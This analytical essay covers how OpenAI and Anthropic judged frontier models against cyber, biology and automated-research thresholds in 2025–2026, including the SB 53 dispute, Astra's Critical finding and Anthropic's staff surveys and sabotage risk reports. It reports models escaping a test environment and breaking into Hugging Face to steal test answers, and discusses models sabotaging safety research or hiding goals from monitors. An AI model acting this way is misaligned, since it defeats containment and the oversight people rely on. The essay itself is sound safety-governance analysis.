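In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, and seven months later it still described the model only as "treated as" High. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and 25 days later it confirmed that Astra did.

### A narrow pass on three tests

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm in these ways and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), carrying out an attack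 from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each:

- Professional capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a program to retrieve a hidden text. The score allows 12 attempts at each puzzle.
- CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks web applications with real flaws, without a description of the flaw or the source code. The score is the success rate of single attempts, because OpenAI wanted to measure consistency.
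- Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed the cutoffs on the first two tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying it as High but asked for harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex got the best score so far on the puzzles but still missed the CVE-Bench cutoff. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale hacking.

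GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It only matched its predecessor on the puzzles, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI gave no figure for the CVE-Bench cutoff in the text of the card, but it probably lay between those scores if 87% was too low and 90% was enough. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were about three successes apart in 102 attempts, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

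The Cyber Range result was more convincing. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. Four of the scenarios were new, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them, so its pass rate dropped from 73% in December to 53% in February. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of the four. One of those two required it to figure out how an unfamiliar program worked, which earlier models had managed only when OpenAI gave them key technical details.

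Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got less alarming results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long attack scenarios in its CyScenarioBench test. On shorter challenges, it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity. The older model succeeded more often at simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and at finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%), and the two tied at 53% on evading detection. Irregular used different supporting software for each model, so the comparison is rough. Still, the evidence for High capability in February was thin and supported little more than a "cannot rule out" finding.

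The label still had practical effects. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI delayed full access for outside developers and restricted high-risk security uses to a programme for vetted professionals.

### What the later cards added

In March, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High for the same reason, in the same words. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports slightly lower scores than GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own tests on CVE-Bench and Cyber Range. But the new model solved five of the 11 long scenarios in Irregular's outside test, which suggested a large advance.

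The evidence for GPT-5.5, in April, was much stronger. The model passed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. OpenAI also had it search for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, in campaigns lasting several days. It found credible leads and turned some of them into partial attacks, but never produced a complete one. OpenAI called this "important evidence" that GPT-5.5 had High capability, and evidence that it did not have Critical capability. Irregular thought the model might remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which is close to the definition of High. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. The same attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

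Even so, OpenAI continued to write that it was "treating" the model as High. This wording made little practical difference by then, since the safeguards were already in place. The results for GPT-5.5 also do not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold two months earlier.

Irregular's results cover the whole period:

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection | Long scenarios solved | OpenAI's determination |
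|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 37% | 41% | 43% | Not reported | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | Treated as High |
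| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | Meets Critical |

The mix of challenges and the testing conditions changed between models, so small differences mean little. On these figures, the largest change in results on long attacks came after OpenAI had begun treating its models as High. After December 2025, the models barely improved at evading detection, which a real attacker usually has to do.

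### The complaint under California law

Within a week of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the accusation as a possible first test of the law, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars.

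The complaint was about safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The framework requires these safeguards for models with High cyber capability, in addition to protections against misuse by customers. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place before the release. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but not in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

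OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

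Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

#### Does a precaution carry every duty?

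The complaint raises the question of whether a precautionary designation triggers all the duties of a confirmed one. OpenAI did not claim an exemption on the ground that the model's High status was unconfirmed. It had written that treating the launch as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", which suggests that all of those safeguards applied and that the only dispute was over what they included.

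OpenAI could instead have argued that its precautions were voluntary and that it could choose which ones to take. The framework attaches duties to models that "reach" High, and OpenAI had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. This might have been a better legal defence, but it would let a developer avoid a duty by not resolving whether a model reaches High. Outsiders would also learn little from the phrase "treated as High", because they couldn't tell which protections came with it.

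The stricter reading has a drawback too, because a company that risks a fine for any gap in its precautionary protections has a reason not to make the designation at all. This argument is weaker under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold when it could not determine whether it had. A developer could also list in advance which duties apply while a model's status is uncertain.

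OpenAI's handling of autonomy is harder to defend than its reading of the framework. It applied the misuse safeguards because it could not rule out High hacking ability. It had a similar doubt about long-range autonomy, since it admitted that it had no robust tests for that either, but there it treated the lack of a demonstration as enough reason to leave the safeguards off.

The system card also contained evidence of autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported that its monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity to misbehave. That is a good reason to think the danger was small, but under OpenAI's interpretation the duty depends on what the model can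 do.

### The Hugging Face incident

The dispute became more serious in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had just released Sol, rating it High in cybersecurity but below Critical because in testing it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets (systems with strong defences).

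In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said that the models seemed to have reached Critical capability. OpenAI didn't say whether they had, but promised a technical report after its review. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that a plain reading of the framework supported the experts. But one route to Critical requires a model to develop exploits "of all severity levels" for previously unknown flaws, and Johnston said it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough.

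The incident weakens the argument that a model is below Critical because it failed in testing. It doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged Sol, because a stronger model was working alongside it. Johnston also renewed the February complaint, arguing that these models could hardly lack long-range autonomy when they had reportedly operated independently for days.

The break-in triggered no disclosure rule under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

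### Astra: what OpenAI restricted and paused

Astra was not one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion in early August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. The measures that it described then and in the later system card included:

- isolated test environments, with limits on network access and tools
- encryption and tighter access controls for the model's weights
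- automatic monitoring of every use in which Astra could operate tools, with staff on call to stop a job
- alignment tests that a version had to pass before employees could use it, followed by a period of limited use
- a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements

OpenAI had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It did so in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the finding about Astra. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it confirmed Critical capability on 1 September.

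The framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company slowed development but did not stop it completely. Whether that was enough depends on the question from February, because the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had. By the time it did, it had written the new requirements and restarted the large run, so the duty to halt had little practical effect.

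A developer that confirms a capability only after its safeguards are ready will never face the strictest duty in its own policy. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason, and a partial pause may have been the sensible response to preliminary evidence.

### The evidence that settled the question

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inconclusive because the model may have learned the answers from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have learned about them from published descriptions.

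In the new test, Astra was still told where to look. OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real, widely used software and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. It had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents working in parallel. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the work. OpenAI wanted to exclude human help because security researchers normally direct such tools towards promising targets and away from dead ends.

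| Target | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, test build | 29 hours | Working attack, but the build lacked some of the defences in the public version |
| Browser, official release | 12 more hours | Working attack |
| Hardened operating system | Within 12 hours | Rise from an ordinary user account to full control |

After the first browser success, the experts discovered that the build they had supplied was easier to attack than the official release. They could give Astra the official release and see if it succeeded again, so they didn't have to estimate how much the difference mattered.

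OpenAI also built a test from 22 software components similar to those in its own systems. Astra broke into ten of them and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown.

### The evidence on the other side

Irregular's tests of Astra had more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, a collection of challenges using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

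These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, because OpenAI described its own browser and operating system as hardened. Irregular may have used stricter defences or given the model less time and computing power. Its sandboxes had no access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web access. The system card doesn't define "fully hardened" or compare the two set-ups.

Astra's successes are better evidence than its failures of whether it can break into a hardened system at all, because the failures might only reflect weak elicitation. But the failures matter for the first route to Critical, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI reported two supervised targets, one browser and one operating system, along with its benchmark results. Irregular's findings show that Astra can attack a wider range of software, but suggest that the best-protected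 systems may still be out of reach.

The second route requires a model, given a general goal, to devise and execute a novel attack strategy against hardened targets. OpenAI did not specify which route Astra had met, though its plain-language summary on 1 September closely matches the first. Calling Astra Critical was reasonable, but the evidence that it can do this kind of hacking is much stronger than the evidence that it can do so against many of the most important targets.

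OpenAI's own employees ran the decisive tests. The company withheld the product names and technical details because attackers might still be able to exploit the flaws, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work. The organisations that maintain the software can check it, though, because OpenAI sent them reports of the flaws.

### Why this doubt closed in weeks

Testers can watch a model break into a computer without harming anyone, because they own the machine, can disconnect it from other systems, and can erase it afterwards. The result is also easy to check. In many of these tests, the testers place a secret on the target that the model should be able to read only by breaking in. If the model returns the secret, they can examine the record to see whether it broke in or found a shortcut. They can then report the flaw to the software's maintainers, who can fix it.

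Biology has no safe equivalent of this test. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical hacking ability, the model's High label in biology was still only a precaution.

The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. Critical cyber capability depends on what the model can do without human intervention, so a few successful runs are strong evidence. High biological capability depends on how much the model helps a novice, which a developer can measure only with a comparison group and many participants.

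This also helps explain why the February doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex lasted longer than the August doubt about Astra, although both concerned hacking. The High cyber threshold is about removing bottlenecks to scaling operations. That depends on what attackers find slow or expensive, so a single working exploit can't show that a model meets the threshold. How quickly a developer can resolve a doubt therefore depends on the threshold's wording as well as the subject.

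Tests on real software are much better at confirming a capability than at ruling it out. If Astra had failed to break into the browser after 41 hours, OpenAI would still have had to decide how much failure was enough to rule the capability out.

The testing can also be unsafe. The Hugging Face break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation, when the models escaped from the environment meant to contain them. Developers can safely demonstrate a dangerous hacking ability only if the isolation holds against that ability.

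## Automated AI research: thresholds declared not crossed despite doubt

When Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure how much a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, they treated the model as dangerous. Anthropic did not do the same when it was unsure about automated AI research. In November 2025, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, despite recording serious doubt, and about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with less confidence each time.

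### The work of an entry-level researcher

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic stressed that a model able to do most of such a researcher's short tasks would not meet the threshold, because the job also requires reliable work on long projects. The company worried that AI research might speed up so much that the company could no longer assess its models in time. It also saw the threshold as an early warning of models independent enough to do serious damage if they had harmful goals.

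A model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. For such a model, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had made them acceptable. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required security strong enough to stop state hackers.

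### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic had two sets of tests for AI R&D-4. In the first, the model worked on machine-learning and programming problems, and Anthropic compared most of the results with what a human expert could do in a given number of hours. The second used scaled-down versions of the company's own research projects and combined the results into one score. Anthropic chose a cautious cutoff of 0.6. A lower score would rule out the capability, and a higher one would call for closer scrutiny.

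Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic later published these results side by side with those of Mythos Preview, all with its standard scaffold:

| Task | Level for comparison | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 300× (40 expert hours) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
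| Writing a compiler, hard cases passed | 90% (40 hours) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Speeding up language model training | 4× (4–8 hours) | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.6 missed all three 40-hour levels. It also narrowly failed a test of a lower capability, completing an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software repairs when Anthropic required more than half. Anthropic could have cited these failures as evidence that the model was below the threshold, but it judged that the automated tests had mostly stopped being useful for this purpose and based its conclusion on staff impressions and a survey.

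This was probably the right choice, because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's kernel score and taken it well past the 40-hour level. The other failures might also have reflected the tools. Anthropic had another reason for caution, because its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the tests and analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such access, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

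### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this one also included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic set no cutoff in advance, though it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of work.

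At first, eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already replace such a researcher. Some of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as zero of 16.

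The written comments were less one-sided. Several people thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some hand-holding it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day. They attributed its limits to context, tools and scaffolding, which they thought would take significant effort to fix. Others said it lacked "taste" and was bad at revising its plans. Anthropic wrote that some respondents felt the model would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. That is consistent with the result of zero out of 16 only if those respondents doubted that anyone could build such scaffolding within three months.

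If zero of 16 people say yes, the share of such staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). For the first answers, when five of the 16 said yes, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 59%. Both calculations assume that the 16 people were a random sample of the staff, which they were not.

Neither result is the probability that Opus 4.6 can do the job. All 16 people were judging the same model, so they could all have made the same mistake. Surveying 1,600 people would give a better estimate of staff opinion but would not test the model any further. A "no" also meant only that the person put the chance below 50%, so the survey would have produced a unanimous "no" even if all 16 had put it at 40%.

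### Was "not crossed" the right finding?

Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. But in the system card for Opus 4.6, it described a "gray zone" in which "the margin to the threshold is unclear", and called its case more tenuous than for any previous model. If the margin was unclear, Anthropic could hardly show that it was sufficient. On a strict reading, Anthropic should have found that it could not rule the capability out, as it did for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons.

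The kernel result supports this reading. The policy let Anthropic disregard advances in how others might improve a model only if those advances would be surprising, and better scaffolding would hardly have been surprising after that result.

In Anthropic's defence, the policy did not define "sufficiently", and Anthropic did ask survey respondents about the next three months. Anthropic had also found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 could not complete but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the survey that the model was below the threshold, though they don't show how far below it was.

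### Writing the report that the threshold would require

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than that one. Each report would meet the standard for the affirmative case, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wanted to follow its policy without relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

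Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February, shortly after the model's release. Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with its decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, a model might distort the results of safety research or hide a weakness in important code. Anthropic's argument has four main claims:

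- Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Its tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason unseen and carry out complex long-term plans makes it very difficult for it to do ambitious harm while Anthropic is monitoring it.

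Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It considered its argument weaker for a model that adopts dangerous goals only in a few situations, because its tests might not include those situations.

METR had access to an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted further analysis in places. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

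#### How this differs from a precautionary designation

Anthropic compared its approach to Opus 4.6 with the one it took to Opus 4 and biological weapons. Both times, it was unsure about the model and did what the threshold required. But it recorded "cannot rule out" for Opus 4 and "does not cross" for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the Opus 4.6 finding would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

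The finding could also have had practical consequences, because if Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6 as crossing AI R&D-4, it would have had to show that the model was far enough below AI R&D-5. Its only tests for AI R&D-5 were preliminary measurements of how much models sped up its own staff.

The two precautions also work differently. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon even if the developer is wrong about what the model can do. A written argument can't block requests, but it is useful if it is correct or if writing it leads the company to find and fix a weakness.

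The sabotage report also relies partly on judgments about capability. The last two of its four claims are about what Opus 4.6 cannot do, and Anthropic supports the fourth partly by citing the model's limits on long software tasks. If the staff survey had underestimated the model, these claims would be weaker too.

### METR's criticism of the survey

The sabotage report did not cover the other danger behind the threshold, runaway acceleration of AI research. Anthropic covered that later in February in its Risk Report, which assessed the overall risk from all its models. By then Anthropic had changed its policy, and the new threshold concerned fully automating, or dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" and again relied heavily on the survey.

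In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. One of METR's objections to the survey was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

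The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the heading above the most important question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their productivity, because of its own trials with programmers.

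METR's most important objection was to the argument itself, because even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level researchers could miss an enormous acceleration in progress. This could happen if models did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the research direction, since no model would have fully replaced a researcher. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields of science.

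#### The missing answer

METR also found a mistake in the result. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person's response as a "no", but told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, and one missing answer. Correcting zero of 16 to zero of 15 raises the upper limit only from 17% to 18%, but Anthropic's summary had wrongly claimed unanimity.

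METR wrote one review of the original text and another that took into account the changes it expected from Anthropic. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding. In the second, METR dropped its objections on those two points and kept the rest.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any important field of research. Evidence from public use is helpful, but it wasn't available when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

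Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redacting sensitive information.

### Mythos Preview: less confidence than before

Under the new policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against two thresholds related to the old AI R&D-4. The first concerns sabotage and applies to models that an organisation relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that can act with moderate autonomy. Anthropic called it "similar in spirit" to AI R&D-4 and judged that it applied to Mythos Preview and several earlier models. This gave the company a clear reason to write a sabotage analysis, which it had previously done despite a "not crossed" finding. It assessed the sabotage risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

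A model crosses the second threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it speeds up AI progress enough to compress roughly two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could do neither, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

This time Anthropic did not use the automated tests in its decision. It surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't talk to them.

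If the one respondent was not among the four, five of 18 people (28%) gave answers suggesting that the threshold was within reach. For Opus 4.6, the figure was five of 16 (31%) before the follow-up conversations. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable at research and engineering, yet the survey results barely differed. The samples were small and the questions may not have been identical, but the survey doesn't seem to be a sensitive measure of a model's ability.

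Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgment, and published some of the model's mistakes. In one case, the model gave two confident, contradictory answers about how Anthropic's software interface worked, and a single test showed that the first was right. In another, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. These examples make the judgment easier to understand, but they can't show how often the model makes such mistakes or whether a person could work around them.

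#### The trend that bent upwards

Anthropic also combined the results of many benchmarks into one capability score per model and measured how quickly its best score was rising. It reasoned that if progress had not accelerated, AI could not be accelerating it. Anthropic found that progress had accelerated, with the recent rate between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it split the period.

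Anthropic gave four reasons why this did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress. First, it had interviewed the people behind the main advances, who attributed them to human research. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic shared only some of the details, and only with outside reviewers. Second, the acceleration happened while the company was building Mythos Preview, before the model could have contributed much. That is true, but for the same reason, a steady trend could not have ruled out acceleration by Mythos Preview.

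Third, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also depends on computing power. Anthropic calculated that this uplift would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power *a* of researchers' output, then 40^*a* = 2, so *a* is about 0.19 and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. But if *a* were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double the pace. Anthropic did not publish its estimate of this relationship, so readers can't check how much room for error it left.

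Finally, some staff had credited the model with major research contributions, but these proved smaller than or different from what they had first thought. Anthropic noted that it had checked only reported contributions, so it might have missed others.

In external testing on an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They had limited the model's time, so it might have done better with more. But the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, which made it unusually suitable for AI.

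### Later determinations

Anthropic again found that the threshold had not been crossed in the mid-2026 card for Claude Opus 5. In August it published another Risk Report that covers automated AI research. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of that report, though it could have. METR found a counting mistake and a gap in the argument in its work on the February report, which suggests that an external review of the August report would have been worthwhile.

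In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High in AI self-improvement. It still applied its internal safeguards against misalignment because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy. Much like Anthropic in its sabotage reports, OpenAI was guarding against a misaligned model without having found that it could automate research. In November, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier.

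This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had overtaken Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework defines High self-improvement as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model can have that effect without replacing anyone. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, so the model might well have met OpenAI's definition of High.

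## Replacing the yes-or-no finding with a statement of overall risk

Anthropic seems never to have settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biological threshold. Nine months after releasing the model, it rewrote its policy so that less would depend on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes an estimate of the risk that remains once its protections are in place. Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is one input to that estimate.

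### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic had built its policy on if-then commitments to add certain safeguards if a model had a certain dangerous ability. Applying them therefore required deciding whether the model had that ability. In explaining version 3 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Its example was the "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where a model passes too many quick tests for Anthropic to argue strongly that the risk is low, but there is too little other evidence to argue strongly that it is high. A model could become much more dangerous without leaving the zone, because its limits depend on the tests as well as on the model.

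Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to measurement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, expects the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

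The difficulty of measuring capabilities is a good reason for Anthropic to describe the evidence differently, but Anthropic needs the argument about competitors to justify promising less.

Version 3 drops the rule that Anthropic must act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. For each threshold, it lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer still has the burden of proof, but it now has to show that the risk is low with protections in place. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this industry-wide standard on its own.

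### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, which protections it has and how well they work, and then rates the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to state whether it believes a model has crossed the relevant threshold, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and disclose where its practice departed from the previous report.

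A variation on the earlier cost calculation shows why the threshold matters less in such a report. With *p* again the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm and *e* the share of it that protections prevent, the remaining risk is

*p* × *L* × (1 − *e*)

With the invented *L* of $10 billion a year, an unprotected model with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold carries an expected harm of $500 million a year. If protections prevent 99% of the harm, even a model that has certainly crossed the threshold carries an expected harm of only $100 million a year. A developer with protections this good can reasonably stop arguing about *p*, but it then has to be right about *e*, because the remaining risk is ten times as high if the protections prevent only 90% of the harm.

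The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then "promptly" share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the previous policy, they had to share a release decision before it took effect. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a model that had crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omitted important information. In February, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require such a review. Since late April, Anthropic has also had to commission an outside review whenever the Trust requests one.

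Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the automated-research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even where no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
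| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons; changed when Anthropic must analyse a single model |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefined the automated-research threshold again; let a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.4 also narrowed the requirement to share the complete report within Anthropic, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

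In its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The only protection it listed against novel weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. The novel-weapons rating therefore depended almost entirely on a judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, which is the kind of finding the new policy was supposed to make less important.

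### The Mythos Preview card

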